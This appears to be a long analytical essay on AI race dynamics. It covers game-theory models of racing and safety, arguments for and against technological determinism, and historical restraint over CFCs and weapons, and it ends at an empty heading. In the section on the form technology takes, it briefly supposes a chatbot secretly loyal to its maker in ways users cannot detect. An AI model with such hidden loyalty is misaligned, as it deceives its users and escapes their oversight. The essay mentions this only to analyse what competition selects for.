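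*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, puts the same point in terms of the chance of doom. If a rival has stopped, building superintelligence alone is worth it only if the chance of success times the value of winning exceeds the chance of doom times the harm it would do. Once the chance of doom is too high for that, the race becomes an assurance game, in which each side does better to stop if the other stops. The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

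According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that it isn't zero. By their own estimates, some of these leaders may therefore be in an assurance game, but that also depends on how much they want to win. One reader pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see winning as the difference between dying and living more or less forever.

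Others argue that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses while the other races always loses. This result is unsurprising, because the formula leaves out the possibility of disaster. The paper's justification is that being overtaken is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a more distant one. Governments may well see the dangers that way, but their view could change. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing undermines itself. Anyone who believes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage should also expect a race for it to risk war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. They see a lack of trust as the obstacle to cooperation.

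How much worse than defeat would disaster have to be? Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, provide formulas for two states that either pause or race, where a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing disaster. Take two equally capable states, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence and nothing for the loser. Their formulas then give these results:

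- If disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

If the loser would still get 30% of the value of a safe win, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Sharing the benefits of AI would therefore make restraint easier. When one state is far ahead, the leader may instead pause out of fear of disaster while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

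These thresholds are only as reliable as the assumed 15%, which Roussel and colleagues chose with surveys of AI researchers in mind. In all the models, though, the answer depends on how governments and companies see the danger. If one government fears disaster and its rival doesn't, the fearful one cannot rely on trust, because the rival really would gain by rushing.

### Racing to the precipice

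So far caution has been all or nothing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team decide how careful to be. Their model, the starting point for much of the later work, has five parts:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *μ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
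- The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI.
- That AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A large *μ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

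Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both take full precautions, each has a 50% chance of winning and there is no disaster. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its chance of winning without a disaster rises to about 54%. Its rival has the same incentive, and each team has reason to keep cutting until both reach a safety level of 0.5. At that point the chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's chance of winning safely has fallen to 25%.

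The general formula comes from weighing a team's gain from a small cut in safety, *ε*, against its loss. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. It also makes the AI riskier in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which reduces the expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

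Armstrong and colleagues then ask what happens when teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to 1. Working through their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Case | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
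|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams and a greater role for skill both lower the risk in every column. Extra teams raise it here, but not when skill counts for a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, a larger field makes it more likely that the winner is a strong team, which has little reason to cut corners.

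Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information about rivals can make a race more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, the average lead is a third, so the winner's average safety level is also a third.

"Enmity" is a slightly misleading name, because *e* measures how much worse losing is than winning, relative to how much worse a disaster is than winning. Two teams that hate each other will have a low *e* if both are terrified of disaster. Convincing rivals that the danger is real can therefore lower *e*, just as making them friends can.

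### When rivals can respond to each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses once and never reacts to the others, but real companies watch each other all the time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed whenever they like. They wrote when several heads of AI companies were calling for a slower pace, and asked whether firms that care only about profit would ever slow down without a government making them.

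In their model, safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capability passes what safety research can handle, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* with its rival's. Suppose that the two firms start level, at the limit of what safety research can handle, and respond only to where things currently stand. What they do then depends on the rate of disaster they would face by racing:

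- **Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*),** they cannot sustain a safe pace, because each gains by racing ahead.
- **Between that and (1 − *g*)*α*,** racing and keeping to a safe pace are both equilibria.
- **Above (1 − *g*)*α*,** a safe pace is still an equilibrium but all-out racing is not. Even against a rival that never slows down, a firm gains by holding back for a while.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.9, they drop to 0.1 and 0.2. If the danger is the same at any distance past the limit, a fifth of the original danger is then enough to make restraint possible. In this model, safety research makes AI safer at a given speed and also reduces what a firm gives up by waiting.

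The least dangerous case may be the most troubling for the public, because firms count only their own lost profits. A risk too small to slow them could still be far larger than the public would accept. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the harm to society.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can develop a model internally without its rival knowing, it can build up a lead before the rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, a safe pace survives only if that delay is short enough. This is compatible with the earlier result about information because the two models deal with different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how strong their rivals are but can do nothing about cheating, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival speed up and respond by racing. A public ranking of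 who is ahead might therefore do harm even where inspections to check who is keeping to an agreement do good.

The threat of a future race is also weaker when AGI is near. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in a given round, and careful progress brings greater benefits along the way than mutual rushing, two patient countries can keep each other cautious by threatening to accelerate. If both expect AGI next year, they have little future cooperation to lose. However, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that countries may have reason to cooperate if the risks of catastrophe build up as they advance.

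*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed how 338 people behaved in such a race, which they played online in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The winner received a prize but could lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

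Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. Looking for other patterns afterwards, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so. This nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe choice for a player who was level in the race and had just played safe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

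Fernández Domingos and Han say that these associations do not establish cause, although their title uses the word "drives". Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one. The risk also fell only on the person who took it, whereas an AI disaster would hit both sides. Still, the study makes it plausible that people match a rival's recklessness, which is how an assurance game would go wrong.

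### How belief in the race feeds it

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by rushing whatever its rival does, but in an assurance game its best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. With the payoffs above, a developer should be careful if it thinks its rival is 60% likely to be careful, and should rush if it puts the chance at 40%. If both developers come to believe that nobody can stop the race, both will rush, and each will take the other's rushing as proof that its belief was right.

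Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, argued in 1993 that superintelligent machines would bring such an advantage that people would do anything to build them first. Fisher and Severini argue that the belief that AI is inevitable can be self-fulfilling, because this competitive pressure acts on people who already hold it. They don't measure the effect.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Technology companies supplied more witnesses than any other group. Leach grouped passages from the hearings by theme and found three recurring ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it.

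William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle." Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle." Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, compared the situation to a gold rush and said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Altman never called AI inevitable, but Leach argues that he assumed it was by presenting only two options: releasing the technology gradually, or building it in secret and releasing it all at once.

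Leach concludes that senators adopted the industry's view of AI. The hearings show that the two groups shared some ideas, but who got them from whom is harder to tell. Senator Booker, for example, spoke of the genie at the first hearing, before Dally did at the third. Blumenthal may have been predicting that a pause was politically unlikely, not saying it was impossible. Leach also doesn't compare these hearings with others in which industry had a smaller role.

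In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) finds similar language in two late-2024 essays by AI company leaders, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman describes history as a series of ages and sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked", a phrase that leaves out people's choices to fund that research. Amodei writes that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI could get it there faster. Barkett argues that both essays make AGI look like the next stage of history and the two leaders' companies look indispensable.

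Some of this reading is strained. Altman writes that the path to the new age is paved with "compute, energy, and human will", and human will is not a force of nature. Amodei's remark is about where politics is heading, and he qualifies it with "if not inevitably". Barkett also acknowledges that a close reading of two texts cannot show whether they persuaded anyone.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues that people outside the companies also treat the future of AI as largely settled, which narrows the choices that seem open to governments. It bases this on texts from three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could kill everyone; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed AI up; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which campaigns against the harm AI does now. The evidence is more mixed than the argument suggests, since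 one of these texts calls for an international halt and another for the right to refuse harmful systems. The paper also cites earlier research on the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which described AI as inevitable. Once a government has invested on that basis, it needs the investment to pay off.

Psychologists have tested more directly how certainty affects people's attitudes, though not towards AI. Before the US presidential election of 2000, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave people different estimates of each candidate's chances. Democrats and Republicans found a candidate more appealing when they thought the candidate was more likely to win. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Kristin Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told people about a planned restriction, such as a lower speed limit. Those who believed it was certain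 to take effect viewed it more favourably, while those who thought it might still fail turned against it.

If attitudes to AI work in the same way, telling people that it is inevitable could make them accept it, but only if they are fully convinced. People who see any chance of stopping it might resist harder. This reasoning extrapolates from speed limits and elections to a much larger question, and from what people feel to what companies and governments do. None of these studies compares decision-makers who had heard that AI is inevitable with similar ones who had not, which a researcher would have to do to show that such talk speeds up the race.

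### What competition leaves open to choice

Competition does narrow a developer's options. In the prisoner's dilemma, a careful developer facing a reckless rival gets 1 when it could have had 2, and no option gives it 3. But 1 is still an option, and a developer that rejects it has decided that restraint costs too much. Whether that is a good excuse depends on the size of the cost and what was at risk. A company that would have gone bankrupt has a better case than one that would have lost two months' lead. (Whether its restraint would have changed the outcome is a separate matter.)

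An equilibrium is also not inevitable. Nobody gains by changing course alone, but the developers could still change course together. In an assurance game, and across the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model, caution is as stable as racing. A developer in that situation who says "our rival would have rushed anyway" is making a factual claim, and others can fairly ask what evidence it had and whether it tried to find out.

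People's decisions partly determine the payoffs. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could share discoveries, merge or agree on common aims. Governments can fine a company that rushes, send inspectors, or promise to share the benefits so that losing matters less. Those who can change the payoffs are more responsible for the outcome than those who can only respond to them. A large developer can often do both, and if it has lobbied against inspections, it would have little basis for claiming that it had no way of knowing whether its rivals were being careful.

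## The case that technology sets its own course

Determinists accept that rivals sometimes agree to change course together, but they don't expect such an agreement to last, because it has to hold in every country that could build the technology, for as long as the technology is worth having. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can slow the water with barriers, but it still reaches the valley floor.

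### The argument for inevitable automation

AI companies appear to have a choice between building tools that help workers and building agents that replace them. Barnett and colleagues think this is a false choice, and their reasoning has four steps:

1. Every invention depends on earlier ones, and people tend to make it soon after the earlier ones are in place.
2. A problem often has only one efficient solution, so societies with no contact arrive at the same technologies.
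3. When a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages, efforts to prevent it fail.
4. AI that replaces workers offers such advantages, and AI that merely helps them cannot keep up.

They conclude that full automation of the economy will come whatever anyone decides now.

Their evidence for the first step is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain the next month. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the US patent office for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton held that this is the normal pattern in science, and that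 discoveries made only once need a special explanation. Barnett and colleagues add an example from AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train OpenAI's language model GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model two years later.

Their second step relies on the example of Mexico. When Hernán Cortés landed in 1519, Aztec and Spanish societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farming, cities on rectangular grids, currency, hereditary nobles, tax officials and professional armies. In biology, vertebrates and cephalopods such as the octopus likewise evolved very similar eyes independently.

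The argument depends mostly on its third step. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery early in the nineteenth century, but people smuggled the designs out. Barnett and colleagues concede that governments have restricted nuclear power, but they say cheap substitutes made that easy, and they regard nuclear weapons as the real test. They think human cloning would take at least decades to give anyone an advantage.

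Barnett and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with cleaning. A vacuum cleaner speeds up a human cleaner, but somebody still has to be in every room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They think the same is true of virtually every job, and write, "We should be glad." They then invite software engineers to apply for work at Mechanize.

### Why separate choices could add up to one path

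In *Do Machines Make History?*, Heilbroner (1967) started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. The remark led him to ask whether technology develops in a fixed sequence and whether each stage imposes a particular kind of society.

Heilbroner, an economist, cautiously concluded that technology develops in a set sequence. His evidence was that inventions are often made simultaneously, that technology makes few sudden leaps (nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700), and that scientists can predict in general terms what it will be able to do decades ahead. He thought the sequence would result from limits on what a society knows and what its workshops can make. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but a useful steam engine had to wait until ironworkers could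 cast large cylinders accurately. Even then, James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit the piston. Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies of the question, and he limited his claim to societies that want to develop productive technology.

These constraints explain why an invention cannot come too early, but not why people who dislike it end up using it. Some twentieth-century writers treated technology almost as an agent with a will. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", Jacques Ellul of *la technique*, and Langdon Winner of autonomous technology. Social constructivists later examined particular inventions in detail and found only people with competing aims. The designers of early bicycles, for example, disagreed about what a bicycle should look like.

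The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who has since become director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on this dispute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he distinguished several ideas that go by the name of technological determinism:

- **Technological politics.** People build their political aims into things. The planners of Paris's straight boulevards made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot.
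- **Technological momentum.** A system becomes costly to leave once people have invested in it. American cities that spread out to suit cars are now hard to turn into places for walking.
- **Unintended consequences.** Nobody foresees what inventions will do, so history drifts. Winner wrote of a sea of such consequences.
- **Competitive selection.** Groups that adopt useful technology outlast or absorb the groups that refuse it.

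In theories of technological politics and momentum, much depends on who builds first, and unintended consequences need not lead to any particular outcome. Only Dafoe's own theory of competitive selection, which he calls military–economic adaptationism, supports anything like the idea that technology follows a set course, as a stream follows a valley.

A community can ignore a new technology for as long as its neighbours do. Once one group uses the technology to become richer or stronger, the others have to copy it or risk losing their resources to that group. Dafoe argues that military and economic competition "forces us through" the door that, according to some historians, technology merely opens. This can happen without anyone wanting the result. It can also happen when wars are rare, because fear of losing one is often enough to make a government reform.

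Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns brought gunsmiths under central control and kept the country largely closed for more than two centuries. Dafoe's claim that Japan forgot how to make firearms is overstated, since its gunsmiths kept making matchlocks. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon that Japan could not match, and said he would bring more when he returned. Within fifteen years Japan had a new government, which set out to learn all it could about Western industry. The shoguns' choice lasted only until a much stronger outsider took an interest, though by then it had shaped the lives of about eight generations.

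Dafoe noticed that scholars who study particular decisions usually conclude that people shape technology, while those who study centuries tend towards determinism. He thinks both can be right, just as wind explains the ripples on the sea and the Moon explains the tides. Evidence from particular decisions is therefore not enough to rule out determinism over centuries.

If so, much depends on the scale at which AI's future is decided. In *AI 2027*, the paths to dystopia depend on what a few companies and ministries decide over a few years, and determinism fits worst at that scale. Dafoe's career suggests that he agrees. He left the research institute he had founded so that he could advise DeepMind's leaders, and he told 80,000 Hours that at pivotal moments a lot depends on the ideas and character of key individuals.

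"Technology sets its own course" can mean that a certain capability will exist, that it will arrive at a certain time and in a certain order, that it will take a certain form, or that it will have certain social results. Determinists have much better evidence for some of these claims than others.

### Will the capability exist?

Bostrom has proposed a modest version of determinism. According to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, it holds that if scientific and technological development does not cease, people will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture sets no date, so it would still be true if full automation arrived in the year 3000. It also doesn't show that a permanent worldwide halt to research is impossible, because it applies only if development continues.

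Barnett and colleagues make a stronger claim, and they list the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently. Drago responds with societies that did not develop along the same path. The Aztecs knew about wheels but put them on children's toys, not carts. The Maya built raised limestone roads, one more than sixty miles long, but had no wheeled vehicles. Drago adds that people in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never formed states, and that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

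The usual explanation for the missing carts is that Mesoamerica had no suitable draught animals. Drago replies that wheelbarrows don't need any, and that the Incas had llamas, which can pull a cart. The llamas are weak evidence, since they lived in the Andes, far from the Aztecs and the Maya. The wheelbarrow is a better objection, because Aztec porters carried loads on their backs.

A determinist can say that local conditions made the wheel less valuable there, or that isolated societies needed more time or more competition. Any of these explanations may be true, but the theory becomes impossible to test if its defenders can always ask for more time, or decide afterwards that an unused technology can't have been very useful. Drago accuses Barnett and colleagues of doing this, and also of narrowing their claim. According to Drago, they first say that technologies in general appear almost spontaneously,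 but end up saying it only of those that give an overwhelming advantage.

The narrower claim is easier to defend, and they could make it testable by naming such technologies in advance and predicting how soon someone will build each one after it becomes feasible. They put this gap at two years for GPT-4 but give no figure for full automation.

Determinists can also protect their theory by disqualifying the exceptions. *No True Scotland*, by Matthijs Maas, examines the grounds on which people decide that a past society wasn't a "real" technological civilisation. If a society must have monumental buildings and a standing army to count, then all civilisations developed them by definition. The archaeological record is also biased towards durable structures such as pyramids. In the second century the Kushans built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that were taller than almost anything in Rome,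 but lightning eventually burned them down.

The determinists' best answer is Heilbroner's later argument, which Maas quotes, that capitalism creates an "economic force field" that guides what people do with inventions. On this view, technical change was more predictable in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. This is plausible, and Maas accepts that recent societies are the better guide. But a determinist who sets aside the Aztecs' lack of carts for this reason must also set aside their street grids and tax officials, which are among Barnett and colleagues' main evidence for convergence.

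Even without the example of the Aztecs, the determinists have a strong case that somebody will eventually build AI that can do most human work, provided that "eventually" may mean a long time. Many countries and companies want it, they can see one another's progress, and the rewards would be enormous.

### When, and in what order?

Kevin Kelly's *What Technology Wants* (2010) brings together much larger collections of simultaneous discoveries. In one survey of 1,718 American academic scientists, 46% said others had anticipated their work once or twice, and another 16% said three times or more. A study of patent disputes over near-simultaneous inventions found that in 45% of them, both sides could show a working model within six months of each other. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because such disputes arise only when two people have invented the same thing at about the same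 time.

The psychologist Dean Simonton assembled 1,546 cases of discoveries made independently by more than one person, and counted how many had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when many people each have a small chance of success. Kelly takes this to suggest that inventors are close to interchangeable. But a Poisson distribution also includes discoveries that nobody makes. If possible discoveries have an average of *m* discoverers each over some period, the share that nobody makes in that period is e^(−*m*).

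| Average number of discoverers | Nobody finds it | One person does | Two or more do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 96% |

If possible discoveries had an average of one discoverer each, about 42% of the discoveries made would have had more than one. A historian would find many cases of simultaneous invention, even though people had missed more than a third of what they could have found. To show that almost nothing gets missed, a determinist needs the average to be high, but then discoveries with a single discoverer should be rare. Merton thought they were rarer than they seem, because scientists often abandon a line of work when somebody else publishes first. He may well be right, but this abandoned work also makes the true average hard to measure.

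The order of inventions is less fixed than the comparison to a stream in a valley suggests. In the magazine Asterisk, Étienne Fortier-Dubois describes a "tech tree" he has built, a diagram of more than 1,550 technologies from stone tools to robotaxis. Arrows connect each invention to later ones that drew on it, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. So Barnett and colleagues are right that inventions depend on earlier inventions, but this dependence determines only part of the order. In two of their examples, people need lenses before they can make a telescope, and generators before they can have electric lighting from a power station. Of the 24 possible orders for these four inventions, six meet both requirements. A society could do all the optics first, or all the electricity first, or alternate.

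This matters for safety because a protective technology often doesn't depend on the dangerous one. Drago points out that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which people could have invented before the car. He also doubts that such steering is easy, because somebody has to spot two workable paths that others aren't already pursuing and foresee where each leads. Fortier-Dubois says that nobody can predict the next big technology, even with his tree. For example, the adhesive tape that went on sale in 1930 helped physicists isolate graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004.

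Inventions can also arrive long after they become possible. The hourglass needs blown glass, which is about 2,000 years old, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans began building mechanical clocks. Barnett and colleagues could fairly reply that an hourglass gives nobody an overwhelming advantage, and that delays are shorter now. Simonton's data support the second point, since the gap between the first and last independent discovery shrank over the centuries.

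In AI, breakthroughs may come very soon after they become feasible. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that important ideas for training neural networks existed long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Once computing is cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, so somebody is likely to make the breakthrough soon. On this view, the price of computing determines roughly when a breakthrough comes, and people's choices affect only the exact timing.

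Drago thinks choices have mattered much more. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, though it could have kept the research secret. Donors promised OpenAI a billion dollars when it was a non-profit, without expecting a return. OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there did not expect it to succeed. Drago believes such decisions brought general AI decades closer, and cites expert forecasts of the time until it arrives, which have become ten times shorter since 2020. But experts may have shortened their forecasts because they learned the problem was easier than they had thought, so the forecasts don't measure the effect of these decisions.

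Dafoe guesses at a far smaller difference in a related case. Researchers worried about safety developed the method of training chatbots on human ratings. Without them, he suggests, companies that needed obedient products might have developed it two years later. Two years is very little on the scale of Tokugawa Japan, but it could be most of the time a government has to write rules before a new generation of AI arrives.

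### In what form?

Kelly believes in technological inevitability, but not down to the details of a design. He thinks the electric light bulb was bound to come, but not specifically as a tungsten coil in an oval bulb. At least 23 inventors made incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, with different filaments, wires and bases.

The differences can matter more than they did with light bulbs. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States independently worked out the formula for the amount of material needed for a nuclear chain reaction. The physicist Spencer Weart compared their papers and found that the teams used different notation and assumptions. Four teams treated the formula as mere theory. Only two built it into their experiments, one of which went on to make a bomb.

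Much of the argument about AI concerns the form it takes, such as whom a system obeys, whether people can follow its reasoning, and whether a few companies run huge general systems or many organisations run small ones. Winner argued that nuclear power suits authoritarian politics because it needs central control and armed protection, while wind and solar power let communities run their own supply. Something similar could be true of large and small AI systems.

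Dafoe gives determinists a good reply. He suspects that the winning design was usually just better, and that historians overstate how often an early accident sent technology down one path. Maas mentions a possible counterexample in AI, the researcher Sarah Hooker's "hardware lottery", in which an approach wins because it suits the chips that people happen to own. But Maas doubts that it permanently locked the field into one approach.

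But competition can only select for features that affect who wins. Customers will abandon a chatbot that ignores their instructions, but not one that is secretly loyal to its maker if they have no way of finding out. Developers and regulators have more freedom over features like that than the history of the light bulb would suggest.

Barnett and colleagues' claim that agents will replace workers, rather than merely assist them, is also a claim about the form technology takes, and simultaneous invention doesn't support it. It rests on the argument about cleaning rooms, which is persuasive wherever a person is the bottleneck. Drago hopes that tools which assist people could keep up, because workers threatened by automation would pay for them, and having so many customers would help developers improve them quickly. He admits that this is speculative. He also relied partly on AI agents being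 clumsy in 2025, and they have improved a great deal since.

### With what social results?

Heilbroner thought that technology shapes society to some extent. A steam-powered factory needs workers who come to one place and keep to its hours, and a complicated production process needs supervisors. But the Soviet Union had no capitalists, even though it used much the same machines as capitalist countries. Heilbroner wrote that Marx would have been nearer the truth if he had said that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. He could predict only that the computer age would bring "the technician and the bureaucrat", not whether capitalists or commissars would be in charge.

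Full automation might remove the need for human technicians and bureaucrats as well. Who is in charge, a question Heilbroner left open, would then determine almost everything about how people live.

Matthew Barnett's own forecasts show how widely outcomes could vary. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Mechanize still expects most people to prosper by living on government payments, investments and charity, and points out that rich countries already redistribute income on a huge scale. Barnett has also written that people might lose their wealth to expropriation or violent revolution. The same technology could lead to any of these outcomes, depending on tax law, who owns the machines and who controls the police, none of which is determined by the argument that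 automation is inevitable.

To conclude that dystopia will come because AI will be built, a determinist must assume that competition selects social arrangements as well as technology. Dafoe's mechanism makes this a serious possibility, and Kulveit and colleagues fear something close to it, as does Keller. If a state that looks after its citizens grows more slowly than one that doesn't, it may eventually lose.

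How quickly a state that supports its citizens would lose to one that doesn't depends on how much it spends on them. Suppose two fully automated states start with equal economies. The first reinvests everything and grows by 30% a year. The second spends a tenth of its output on its citizens, reinvests the rest and grows by 27%. The first state's economy would be 1.6 times as large as the second's after 20 years, 3.2 times after 50 and about ten times after a century. A 1.6-fold lead would not make it safe to attack a nuclear-armed country, though a tenfold lead might if nothing had changed in the meantime.

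Growth at such rates would run into shortages of land and energy, and states might agree to limit the competition. Dafoe says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, which weakens the pressure his theory depends on. A worldwide dystopia is inevitable only if competition would eliminate every large region that keeps its people free and well off, and simultaneous inventions are not evidence that it would.

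## When societies have held back or redirected a technology

Barnett and colleagues expect restraint to fail whenever a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Since the 1960s, governments and scientists have tried to give up or restrict several dangerous technologies. Some of these efforts have lasted and others have collapsed, including one that failed in secret while most of the world thought it was working.

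### The ozone layer

Manufacturers once put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first only limited CFCs. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol, and later amendments ended almost all CFC production, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest.

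Users gave up little, because refrigerators still worked with other gases. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell the replacements. Rich countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch, and treaty members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined.

Governments report their own production of ozone-depleting gases, but scientists can check by sampling the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again. The ban survived this serious breach because CFC-11 spreads around the whole planet, so the emissions could not be hidden.

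### Biological and nuclear weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, make or stockpile such weapons. Nixon gave up an existing arsenal, but he still had nuclear weapons, and his advisers thought biological weapons were too slow and unpredictable for the battlefield. They also worried that poorer countries could copy the weapons cheaply.

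The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own programme, which at its height employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after scientists began to defect in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Negotiators then spent years designing inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. No government now admits to having biological weapons, though the US State Department accuses Russia and North Korea of keeping programmes.

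Diplomats started too late to prevent the invention of nuclear weapons. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) note in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* that in January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, six governments asked the United Nations to deal with atomic energy. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors check their nuclear material.

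Nine states have nuclear weapons today, though many others could have built them. *Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas's essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, most of which they abandoned. Sweden dropped its plans in the 1960s. Taiwan and South Korea stopped under American pressure. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and let inspectors verify that it had. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances that Russia later broke, so restraint can harm the state that practises it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also failed to stop North Korea, which withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

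### Encryption

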